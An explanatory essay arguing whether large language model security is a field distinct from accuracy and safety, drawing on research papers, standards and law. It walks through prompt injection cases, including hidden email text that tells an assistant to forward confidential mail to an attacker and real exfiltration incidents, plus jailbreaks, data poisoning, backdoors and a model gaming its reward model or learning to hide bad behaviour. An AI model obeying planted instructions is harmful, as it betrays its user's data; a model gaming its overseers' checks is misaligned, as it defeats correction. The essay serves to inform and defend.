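# Security of Large Language Models as a Concern Distinct from Accuracy and Safety

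## What security means for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Security means protecting the model and whatever it has access to from people who deliberately try to misuse or subvert it. Accuracy is how often the model's output is correct on inputs from ordinary use, and safety is the prevention of harm to people or to the system's surroundings, whatever the cause. A model can give correct answers and do little harm in ordinary use and still be insecure, because an adversary, meaning a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail, has no reason to choose ordinary ones.

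### One stream of text

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, most of which are words or parts of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

A company that builds a product on a model usually opens this text with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that describes the assistant's job. The software then adds the user's request and any documents it concerns. Developers train models to continue such text by following the instructions, and this mostly works. But the model receives everything as a single sequence. David C concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model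 therefore has no separate categories for "data" and "instructions", only a next token to predict.

Older technologies had a version of this problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, credits the fix to Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers fixed this too, with a way of submitting queries that prevents the database from executing the visitor's text. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent, since every current defence tries to add a distinction between commands and data to a technology that lacks one.

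A chatbot with no access to private data or tools can do damage only through what appears on the screen. With that access, it can do more damage. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call). The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model processes it along with everything else. For example, when a model opens an email, the content of the message reaches it as a tool result, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains. A model that takes actions through tools is an agent. It can receive text from strangers, and the text it writes can have effects outside the conversation.

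In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude gained one such ability. It could already check a Gmail account and summarise what it found, and Android Authority (2026) reported that it could now send mail as well. David C's rule for judging how much such a step matters is that once a system calls tools based on a model's output, a successful attack lets the attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to those tools.

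### An email assistant that fails in three ways

Suppose an assistant can read one person's inbox and calendar and send mail for them. A client in London proposes a meeting on 03/04, meaning 3 April, but the assistant enters 4 March. This is a failure of accuracy. Nobody intended the error or profits from it, and a developer can measure how often such errors occur by testing the assistant on a few thousand messages that contain dates. *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, a September 2026 Engadget article, distinguishes the risk that an assistant will send mail with errors in it, which requires no attacker, from the risk of an attack.

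Some weeks later, the user asks for a summary of the day's messages and mentions having slept badly since a divorce. The assistant gives an entirely correct summary but adds an unprompted suggestion to stop taking prescribed antidepressants. This is a safety failure, and again there is no attacker.

A security failure requires an attacker. Anthropic described an example in November 2025. A user asks an assistant to read recent mail and draft replies to any meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor inquiry but also contains white text on a white background, which the user cannot see but the model processes like any other text. This hidden passage instructs the assistant to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the attack works, the user receives the drafts and has no reason to suspect anything.

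The assistant is supposed to forward mail, and sending the same messages to the same address would have been correct if the user had asked for it. The only fault is that the instruction came from someone else. A test that checks only whether an output is right, or whether its wording is harmful, will miss that fault.

Working versions of this attack exist. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes one against Superhuman AI, a commercial email assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a single untrusted message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled. The data got out because the product was allowed to load images from a Google address, so the leak did not require permission to send mail. The company has since fixed the flaw. In December 2026,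 researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email could extract confidential data before anyone opened it. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers.

Both cases show that the attack can succeed against a product in commercial use, but not that criminals have profited from it. There is some direct evidence that criminals are attempting it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions and were designed to manipulate both AI assistants and the people who use them.

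The forwarded mail also harms the user, so under the broad definition it is a safety failure too. Some researchers define safety more narrowly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) calls a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, and explicitly excludes intentional harm. The stolen mail is therefore not a safety failure under this definition, though the bad medical advice still is. Researchers still dispute which usage is better.

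### Average case and worst case

The standards behind these judgements differ in a way that a little notation makes exact. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, and $L(f,x)$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output on $x$ is, with zero for an output that is fine. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs, that is, the inputs users really send and how often they send them. The expected loss is

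$$R_{\text{average}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,L(f,x)\,]$$

In words: draw inputs the way ordinary use draws them, and take the average of the losses. Common inputs weigh heavily in this figure and rare ones hardly at all. For security the relevant quantity is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{x \in A}\, L(f,x)$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs that the adversary is able to supply. In words: of everything the attacker could send, take the input that does the most damage, and count only that. The distribution $D$ has dropped out. How rarely an input turns up in ordinary use makes no difference to someone who can type it in.

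*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that in safety, reducing accidents usually means minimising expected loss, while security is a minimax game in which the developer tries to minimise the largest loss an adversary can inflict. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly pairs accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance.

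Qi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a fault that accident would trigger one time in a million. Suppose the email assistant has such a fault: one message in a million, through some odd combination of words, causes it to forward the whole inbox. Set the loss at 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1 = 0.000001$$

and the worst-case loss is 1. A developer who tests the assistant on 10,000 randomly drawn messages has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault at all. In a million random messages it should appear about once, and there is still a 37% chance that it does not appear. An attacker who knows one of the triggering messages sees it every time. If that attacker writes to a thousand users, a thousand inboxes leak.

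If the developers now find and remove nine tenths of the triggering messages, the expected loss falls tenfold, which would be an excellent result for an accident. But the worst-case loss is still 1 as long as the attacker can find any of the remaining messages. This is why security researchers, as Qi and colleagues remark, judge defences in a more binary way than safety researchers do. One successful adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, largely discredits that defence.

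The calculation assumes the attacker already has the input. Finding it by random guessing would take about a million attempts on average, which may or may not be practical. But attackers have better methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe searches that adjust an input step by step until the model complies, and others in which a second language model writes and refines the attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the same input always has the same effect. Most products choose tokens partly at random, so a given attack may work on some tries and fail on others. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. An attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, and if each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. In its November 2025 tests, Anthropic allowed a simulated attacker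 100 attempts in each test environment, and it described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what they can do and what they want, and the adversary's abilities determine $A$. For the email assistant, $A$ is very large, since anybody who has the address can put almost any text into the inbox. A developer could shrink $A$ by having the assistant process mail only from known contacts. The developer could instead cap $L$ without changing $A$. If the assistant loses its access to sensitive tools whenever it processes a stranger's message, the most damaging input does less damage. David C favours this second kind of limit, which ordinary software enforces and which does not rely on the model resisting anything.

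### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has long sorted the things worth protecting under three headings, and they carry over to language models without much strain.

Confidentiality means that restricted information reaches only people with a right to it. The forwarded mail breaches confidentiality.

Integrity means that a system performs its intended function and that its data stay free from unauthorised manipulation. A supplier might send the email assistant a quotation with hidden text that makes it leave a cheaper competitor out of its summary of the week's offers. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which planted text made models summarise sources wrongly or suppress some of them. An assistant could also produce the same summary, word for word, through plain error, which would be a failure of accuracy. The omission is a breach of integrity when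 someone arranged it without authority.

Availability means that authorized users can use a system when they need it. An attacker can plant a short passage that instructs the model to do a long, pointless task before it answers, or that says the model is not allowed to use its search function. The user of the email assistant then waits, or gets no search results, and may never learn why.

One kind of attack fits less easily into the categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A user can talk a model into producing something its developer forbids without leaking a secret or interrupting the service. Qi and colleagues class this as a breach of integrity because the user has broken the developer's guardrail, which they consider part of the system. Vassilev and colleagues put it in a fourth category, misuse enablement.

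### The main attacks

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no right to instruct it. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or message that the model reads, such as the vendor's email.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules on what it may produce. Common approaches include role-play and putting the request into a form the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a less common language.

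Training data extraction recovers passages of a model's training text by querying the model. It exploits memorization, in which a model stores training passages in a form it can reproduce. The recovered text can include private email addresses and telephone numbers.

An attacker poisons training data by adding or altering examples so that the finished model misbehaves in a way they have chosen. Often the aim is a backdoor, which makes an otherwise normal-seeming model misbehave when its input contains a particular word or phrase.

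Theft of model weights is the unauthorised copying of the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further until it no longer refuses anything.

| Attack | Attacker | What the attacker needs | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A way to place text where the model will read it | Usually the user |
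| Jailbreak | The user | Ordinary access to the model | The developer, and anyone the output is used against |
| Training data extraction | Anyone who can query the model | Ordinary access, often many queries | People and publishers whose text was in the training data, and the developer |
| Poisoning of training data | Someone who can add to or change the training data | Control of a small part of that data | The developer, and users of the finished model |
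| Theft of model weights | An intruder or an insider | Access to the machines that store the weights | The developer, and anyone the thief uses the model against |

A jailbreak differs from an indirect prompt injection most clearly in the role of the user. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in an indirect injection, as Vassilev and colleagues stress, a third party mounts the attack and the user is often the victim. The two are easy to confuse because the same wording often works for both, and because users can also commit prompt injection directly, by typing text that overrides the instructions of the company whose product they are using. A safeguard that looks for malicious users does not protect the owner of the email assistant, whose own request was innocent.

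Poisoning happens long before anyone uses the model. Developers gather training text from the open web, and some published datasets are only lists of web addresses from which to download it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content, which requires no access to the developer's computers.

Carefully built queries can also expose part of a model's weights. Researchers have used them to recover one layer of the weights of commercial models, a technique that Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. One layer is far less than the working copy an intruder gets by stealing the files. A full copy also makes other attacks easier, because its holder can search for damaging inputs in private, with access to all the model's internal values and no limit on attempts. Inputs found this way on one model often work on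 others.

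## The case for security as a field of its own

The case for treating security as a field of its own rests mainly on the fact that every prompt injection, jailbreak and theft of weights involves a person who can try something else when the first plan fails. Suppose the developers of the email assistant learn that it confuses British and American dates, and they train it on a few thousand corrected examples. The error rate falls and stays down, because people don't change how they write dates to get around the fix. If the developers also train the assistant to ignore white text on a white background, an attacker who notices will hide the instruction some other way. The number of attacks they stopped last month is therefore a poor guide to how many they will stop next month.

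Qi and colleagues made this argument most fully in May 2024. They compare safety and security by what each protects, its threat model, how it frames its problem, and how governments and courts handle it. They describe the contrasts as habits that two research communities formed separately, and they note several exceptions.

### What each field protects, and from whom

The distinction between what safety and security protect is older than language models. *Identifying common grounds for safety and security research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2005 formulation by Barnes, who worked on software, that in safety the system must not harm the world, and in security the world must not harm the system.

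One incident can involve both security and safety, as when the email assistant forwards confidential mail to an attacker. Qi and colleagues treat such an incident as a security failure that leads to the kind of harm safety work is meant to prevent. Safety therefore often depends on security, because a safety measure does not protect against an attacker who can switch it off.

Qi and colleagues argue against folding security into safety because researchers gain something by studying a property separately from the harm that follows when it breaks. For example, a researcher can test whether a model's refusals survive an attack without first settling how dangerous the forbidden text would be, which is disputed. Broken guardrails are likely to cause more harm as models become more capable, so researchers should learn how to protect them before then. The two kinds of work also require different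 skills. Safety researchers need to understand how people and institutions use a system, whereas security researchers need practice at inventing attacks and testing defences against opponents who know how those defences work.

The threat models differ in a similar way. Most safety research considers harm that nobody planned, for example from a badly specified goal or from conditions unlike those in the training data, while security research assumes an adversary from the start. Qi and colleagues conclude that the same protective measure needs separate assessments for safety and security. For example, developers align models by training them on human judgements of good and bad answers. This training is useful for safety because it reduces accidental harm, but it fails as a security measure because jailbreaks get round it. Critics sometimes overlook the safety benefit and take jailbreaks as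 proof that the training is worthless.

Image recognition offers a precedent for judging security separately from reliability. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2019 that a defence against maliciously altered images made a classifier much more reliable on images with ordinary distortions, even though attackers had already learned to beat the defence. It would have been discarded if it had been judged only on security.

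The two threat models are not always easy to tell apart. Some people give a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun. This happened in 2016 with Microsoft's Tay, which began producing offensive messages within a day of its release. Those users chose their inputs deliberately, but few resembled the determined adversary described in security papers.

### Estimating a risk that reacts

Accidental failures are fairly stable once identified. With enough data, engineers can estimate how often each kind occurs and work on the common ones first, although rare failures may still surprise them. Developers assume the same stability in much of a model's safety training. They collect a large set of requests that the model should refuse and train it to refuse them, which reduces the expected loss over that fixed set.

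Qi and colleagues judge security by the worst case and put little trust in historical frequencies, because an adversary looks for whatever the collected data left out.

This seems the strongest of their contrasts because it follows from the opponent's ability to learn rather than from how universities or ministries divide their work. The contrasts in governance and liability do depend on such arrangements, and the case for them relies on examples from older industries.

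### Lessons from aviation, medical devices and nuclear power

In aviation, safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for operating them. A perfectly maintained aircraft can still be hijacked, so there are also security measures, such as screening passengers and cargo, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting armed officers on some flights. Safety and security staff have different training, and an airline cannot substitute one group for the other.

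Medical devices are the most telling precedent because safety regulation already existed there and still failed to ensure security. The Food and Drug Administration's quality rules required US manufacturers to manage the risks of their designs. Yet the agency had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. Qi and colleagues infer that regulators have to name security explicitly if they want companies to deal with it. This is evidence from a single industry, but it fits the claim closely.

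Nuclear power shows why governments might want to discuss safety and security separately. When the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries, it found safety technology easier to share, because details of its security arrangements could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Similarly, an AI company can publish a method for reducing medical errors at little risk, but it would be unwise to publish a map of the network that holds its model weights. The nuclear example does not support isolating the two fields, however, since the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the nuclear safety and nuclear security communities would benefit from working together more closely.

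Nuclear negotiators also had trouble with vocabulary. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), and Li and colleagues add German (*Sicherheit*) and Finnish (*turvallisuus*). French has two words, but English speakers can easily confuse them because *sécurité* means safety and *sûreté* means security. Qi and colleagues worry that American negotiators might propose an "AI safety" agreement meant to include security, while their counterparts, used to separate talks on safety and security in other fields, expect something narrower.

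The linguistic evidence is a reason to draft carefully, but it supports little else. German uses one word, "Sicherheit", for both safety and security, yet German speakers can still distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. The number of words a language has for safety and security therefore doesn't establish whether they are one problem or two.

The argument from liability is more tentative, and Qi and colleagues call this area of American law murky. A company that released a model with no guardrails could, with some caveats, be liable for the damage it caused. If the company had followed best practice and users bypassed its guardrails to do harm, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. The weaker the industry's defences, the harder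 it is to show that any one company fell short, which gives developers an awkward advantage. A mature security field would at least give courts a standard of reasonable care.

### Drawing the line at intent

A year later, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, proposed a simpler division in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or the conditions of use. They define security as remaining resilient against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem requires an asset worth attacking, a vulnerability in the system that protects it, and an adversary intent on exploiting that vulnerability. In a talk of the same title, Lin (2025) illustrated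 the distinction by imagining a world without malicious intent, where nobody would need security but people would still need safety because bridges would still collapse.

The paper illustrates the division with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message $m$, so Alice computes a short number from it, a checksum, and sends both:

$$S = \mathrm{CRC}(m)$$

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a public formula that anyone can apply. Bob applies it to the message he receives, $m'$, and compares his result with $S$. If the two differ, he knows something went wrong. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly scrambled message passes the check about once in 4.3 billion times.

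Now suppose that Eve controls the line and wants Bob to receive a different message. She writes $m'$, computes $\mathrm{CRC}(m')$ herself and sends Bob the matching pair. His check succeeds every time. A longer checksum would make noise even less of a threat and would not slow Eve down at all. Alice needs another tool, a message authentication code (MAC), which also depends on a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob hold:

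$$S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$$

Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she has no practical way to compute the value that Bob expects.

The analogy strongly supports the case for separate expertise. A checksum is excellent at catching accidental errors but gives no protection against Eve, and an engineer who tested it only against noise would have no reason to suspect a weakness. However, the analogy makes AI security look more advanced than it is. Cryptographers can give Alice a tool that works, while developers of language models have nothing comparable for telling a legitimate instruction from a planted one. The tools used for AI security and safety are also much more alike than a checksum and a secret key. The security defences that Lin and colleagues list include cleaning up inputs and training models on attacks, while their safety list includes content filters and training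 on human feedback.

Lin and colleagues build on the earlier paper by Qi and colleagues, but the two papers sometimes classify the same case differently. For example, a user might ask a model for malicious code and get it because the developer never trained the model to refuse. Lin and colleagues count preventing such deliberate misuse as security. Qi and colleagues consider malicious use directly contrary to the aims of safety, so they count training the model to refuse as a safety measure. They treat it as a security matter when someone tries to defeat that refusal.

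Intent is also hard to apply as a criterion. Lin and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car as causing a security breach, and the crash that follows as a safety failure. But their definition limits safety to unintended harm, and the attacker intended the crash. Reading "unintended" as "unintended by the developer" can fix the definition, but then every successful attack that hurts somebody is also a safety failure, and intent separates only the causes of harm, not the harms themselves. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem because they distinguish aims, and one event can defeat two aims.

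Lin's talk made the boundary less sharp by placing failures on a scale from pure accident to pure attack, with hardware failure near one end, negligence in the middle, and a targeted attack at the other end. This is more realistic, but it leaves open who should deal with a company that ignored a known flaw until an attacker found it.

### Where rules and funders draw the line

Public bodies had begun to separate security from safety before either paper appeared. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics. Accuracy belongs to a third, "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the rest. NIST also refers readers concerned with safety to practice in transport and healthcare, and those concerned with security to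 its own Cybersecurity Framework.

NIST does not, however, separate safety from security by intent. It considers a system safe if, under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, whatever the cause of the danger. Resilience covers unexpected adverse events, including some that no attacker causes. The framework, which NIST is now revising, therefore supports the view that safety and security are different properties, but it offers little support for where Lin and colleagues draw the boundary.

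European law comes closer to their position. The EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single article, which applies to the systems it classes as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, with backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its examples include poisoned training data, inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The term "unauthorised third party" easily fits a stranger who plants instructions in an email, but it fits a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot less well.

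In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) trace this division between unintentional and intentional causes to the Commission's first draft. They also find that the division conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include unintended events.

Nobody yet knows how well the division works in practice. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to one group of high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from August 2028. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

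Research funders have most clearly separated safety from security and accuracy. In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million for work on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks. NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million under the programme.

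The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, was already funding work on adversaries. Four years earlier it had started the GARD programme, whose call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation methods that would make machine learning significantly more robust to attack. DARPA's *GARD* page says researchers often measured robustness in simplistic ways that might be irrelevant to security. Teams from IBM, Google Research and elsewhere built a shared testing platform and a toolbox of attacks and defences, both now open to other researchers.

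The two programmes divide the work in practice, but DARPA did not keep the terms "security" and "safety" separate. Its announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), called attacks on machine learning an "acute safety challenge".

In its call, the NSF also asked for resilience to extreme events and "unknown unknowns", and for tests under realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions, which complicates the claim that safety researchers think in averages. Safety engineers have always worried about rare events, such as a storm that brings down a bridge. The contrast between safety and security is therefore narrower, but on balance still convincing, because an attacker can look for a system's weakest point and target it, which a storm does not do.

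### What falls between the fields

If two fields each have their own funders, rules and experts, some problems may belong to neither. In 2023, for example, NSF's programme excluded work on adversaries when chatbots were coming into wide use. DARPA's GARD programme was the obvious alternative for a proposal on attacking chatbots, but it was planned around images, with video and audio to follow, and its announcement did not mention text. Lin claimed on one slide that proposals about "Secure Learning-Enabled Systems" had all been declined, as an example of the harm done by confusing the terms. This is an anecdote, since he gave no numbers and did not name the funder. A programme that openly excludes a topic can also be expected to decline proposals on it, and other programmes may have taken up the work.

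Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones, a specific duty of cybersecurity (protection against attackers) but no matching duty of robustness (protection against faults). The Act's general duty to reduce systemic risks may cover part of this gap.

Outside AI, research on safety and research on security rarely overlap. Li and colleagues searched a large database for papers published up to 2019 and found 190,963 with "safety" in the title, 57,910 with "security", and only 617 with both. That is about 1% of the security papers, but the figure exaggerates how much the two fields neglect each other. Much of the safety research concerned medicines and patients, and much of the security research concerned computer networks, so most of the researchers had no subject in common.

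Qi and colleagues accept that separating safety from security has costs. They propose that anyone who manages AI risks should name both and pursue them as distinct aims within one process, not as two independent fields. A regulator who promises "AI safety" may mean to include protection against attackers, while the officials who carry out the policy assume that this is someone else's job. Model developers can make the same mistake, and Qi and colleagues found security almost absent from one prominent model report that discussed safety at length. They also want people who test models to state their threat model, because testing with plainly worded harmful requests reveals little about how a model would withstand a determined attacker.

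Managing security together with accuracy and safety matters most where these aims conflict. Adversarial training, which adds attacks to a model's training data, makes the model harder to fool but can reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many slightly altered copies of an input and returns the majority answer, can also reduce accuracy. A security team working alone might accept that loss without noticing whom it affects. These findings come from image classifiers, and the loss of accuracy may differ in language models.

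The opposite mistake is to reject a useful safety measure because it is not secure. Developers can watermark a model's text with a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-made. This helps when nobody is trying to hide the text's origin, but an attacker who knows enough about the system can reword the text until the pattern disappears, and perfect detection may be impossible even in theory. Qi and colleagues observe that legislators sometimes write rules suited to cases without an attacker and expect them to work against attackers too.

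The proposal comes from a position paper, which doesn't compare organisations that manage the two aims jointly with those that don't. The medical-device case supports naming security explicitly, but it doesn't show whether one team or two should do the work. The paper also doesn't explain how to choose when a defence would make an assistant more secure against attackers but worse at its job. NIST's framework doesn't resolve this either. It tells organisations to balance the characteristics of trustworthy AI against each other according to the values at stake in each use.

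## The case for security as a part of safety

The main attraction of treating security as a part of safety is that developers can choose between a more secure assistant and a more useful one by comparing the harm each would lead to. Suppose a defence would prevent one theft of confidential mail a year but make an email assistant miss fifty urgent messages from a hospital. A team that counts only successful attacks would adopt the defence, while a team that counts all the harm to users might not.

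The argument is that attacks matter because people lose money, privacy or health, and the loss is the same size whether a criminal or a bug caused it. If hidden text in an email made the assistant swap one harmless synonym for another, the attack would have succeeded but nobody would be worse off. If safety means preventing harm whatever the cause, security is the part of safety that deals with intentional harm.

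A promise of safety that doesn't account for attackers is also of little use to anyone they can reach through a public email address. In the talk *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, Song (2023), a security researcher at Berkeley, drew on the history of cybersecurity to urge people who develop and deploy machine learning to take attackers into account.

Qi and colleagues think researchers should study a weakness before anyone settles how much harm it does, so the dispute is partly about whether to choose which weaknesses to study by the harm they do.

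### Two research agendas

Safety researchers began with a narrower definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), one of the field's founding agendas, was about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that goes wrong without anyone interfering with it. The robot might knock over a vase because the direct route is quicker, or switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might throw away a phone because nobody has time to check each of its decisions, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean. It might also use a harsh chemical in an office because the chemical worked well in a factory.

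"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, includes security in a list of related problems near the end and describes it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. A footnote distinguishes security from abuse. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognition system, while abuse concerns attacks that use an AI system as the weapon, such as a criminal training a program to break into websites. A jailbreak can involve both, since the user subverts somebody else's model and may then use its output against other people.

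"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is weak evidence for keeping security and safety apart. It lists security under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and Amodei and colleagues expected useful overlap between security and their own topics. They chose to write about accidents but did not argue that attacks belong to a different field.

Five years later, two of the same authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, helped write a revised agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It defines safety research as machine learning research that aims to make adoption of the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. The definition does not depend on whether harm is intended. The agenda divides the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which concerns the setting in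 which people use a model.

Robustness includes withstanding both rare events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes, and attackers, which researchers call adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an attacker who learns to evade a malware detector. They criticise the field for concentrating on changes too small for people to notice, because malware authors don't need to make their software look almost identical to a harmless program.

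The discussion of attackers also extends to monitoring, which includes the search for backdoors, and to systemic safety, because an intruder could take control of a well-behaved model through the ordinary software around it. An appendix lists twelve research problems and marks six as helping against adversaries and deception. The reasoning is that work on any one area leaves gaps, since a model with well-chosen goals can still do harm if someone manipulates its inputs or breaks into the computer that runs it.

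Hendrycks and colleagues do not argue against a separate security field, so their paper is mainly an example of a broad safety agenda. Its intended readers may have influenced its contents. Hendrycks later explained in a co-written post that the paper addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Academics were already familiar with adversarial robustness.

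Other writers adopted the broader usage. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) in a series of briefs on key concepts in AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 agenda as wider than the 2016 one, but attributes the difference to monitoring and systemic effects, not attackers.

Hendrycks and colleagues included attacks in safety but did not make them a priority. They gave adversarial robustness a middling score for importance and rated it the least neglected of their twelve problems, because it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. But they noted that few people were working on unforeseen kinds of attack.

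### When one model judges another

The same paper gives a reason to study attacks even where no criminal is involved. Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a second model, called a reward model. People rate a sample of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Write $r(y)$ for the rating that answer $y$ deserves and $e(y)$ for the reward model's error. The predicted rating is

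$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + e(y)$$

Training can raise this sum by making the answers better, or by moving towards answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, and the best of them deserves 90 points out of 100. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly but gives the remaining one, which is nonsense, 100 points instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.01 points. But if training reaches the nonsense answer, it will tend to stay there, because no other answer scores as high.

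The difference between average case and worst case matters here for the same reason as in an attack, but with the training process in place of the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that reward models need adversarial robustness and recommend regular tests for loopholes. They give this problem, which they call proxy gaming, their highest importance score.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the argument to most plans for aligning advanced AI. Such plans usually have a main system, which acts in the world, and helper models that train or check it. If the main system can fool a helper, the plan may fail. The paper assesses this risk by the main system's ability and incentive to fool the helper. It rates the risk high where the helper's scores drive training, as a reward model's do, and low to medium where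 the main system only imitates human examples or the helper only inspects a model. Even inspection creates some pressure towards fooling the helper, because developers may change or abandon a training run that fails it. These ratings are FAR.AI's judgements, not measurements.

Its evidence that strong models can be fooled included an experiment on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The researchers used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo.

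FAR.AI pointed out that the "adversary" may simply be the routine that adjusts a model's weights during training. This is a problem for Lin and colleagues, who define security by intent. A training routine has no intent, yet a developer who wants a reward model to withstand it has to look for the most damaging input, as a security researcher does. This is probably the best technical reason for keeping security and safety together.

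However, the argument gives little reason to prioritize protecting the owner of the email assistant. FAR.AI was most concerned about helpers, and thought an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it. It was worried about catastrophes, and a leaked inbox is not one. A field that ranks problems by their worst consequences can count prompt injection as a safety problem and still rank it near the bottom.

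Some safety researchers also doubted that helpers need to be so robust. They replied that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently tends to give. If people keep rating new answers during training, they will mark down the nonsense, and the reward model will learn from the correction. A reward model that is easy to fool therefore requires more human ratings, which gives companies a commercial reason to make it more robust. Developers can also penalise a chatbot for straying too far from its original behaviour, or use a method that learns directly from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. On this view, a fooled reward model usually leads to a worse product rather than a disaster.

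Defenders of the original argument replied that people might have to correct an enormous number of flaws one at a time. They expected the problem to grow when developers want a model to outperform humans, because that may require more training than human raters can keep up with. If training rewards bad behaviour in the meantime, later corrections may either remove it or teach the model to hide it better.

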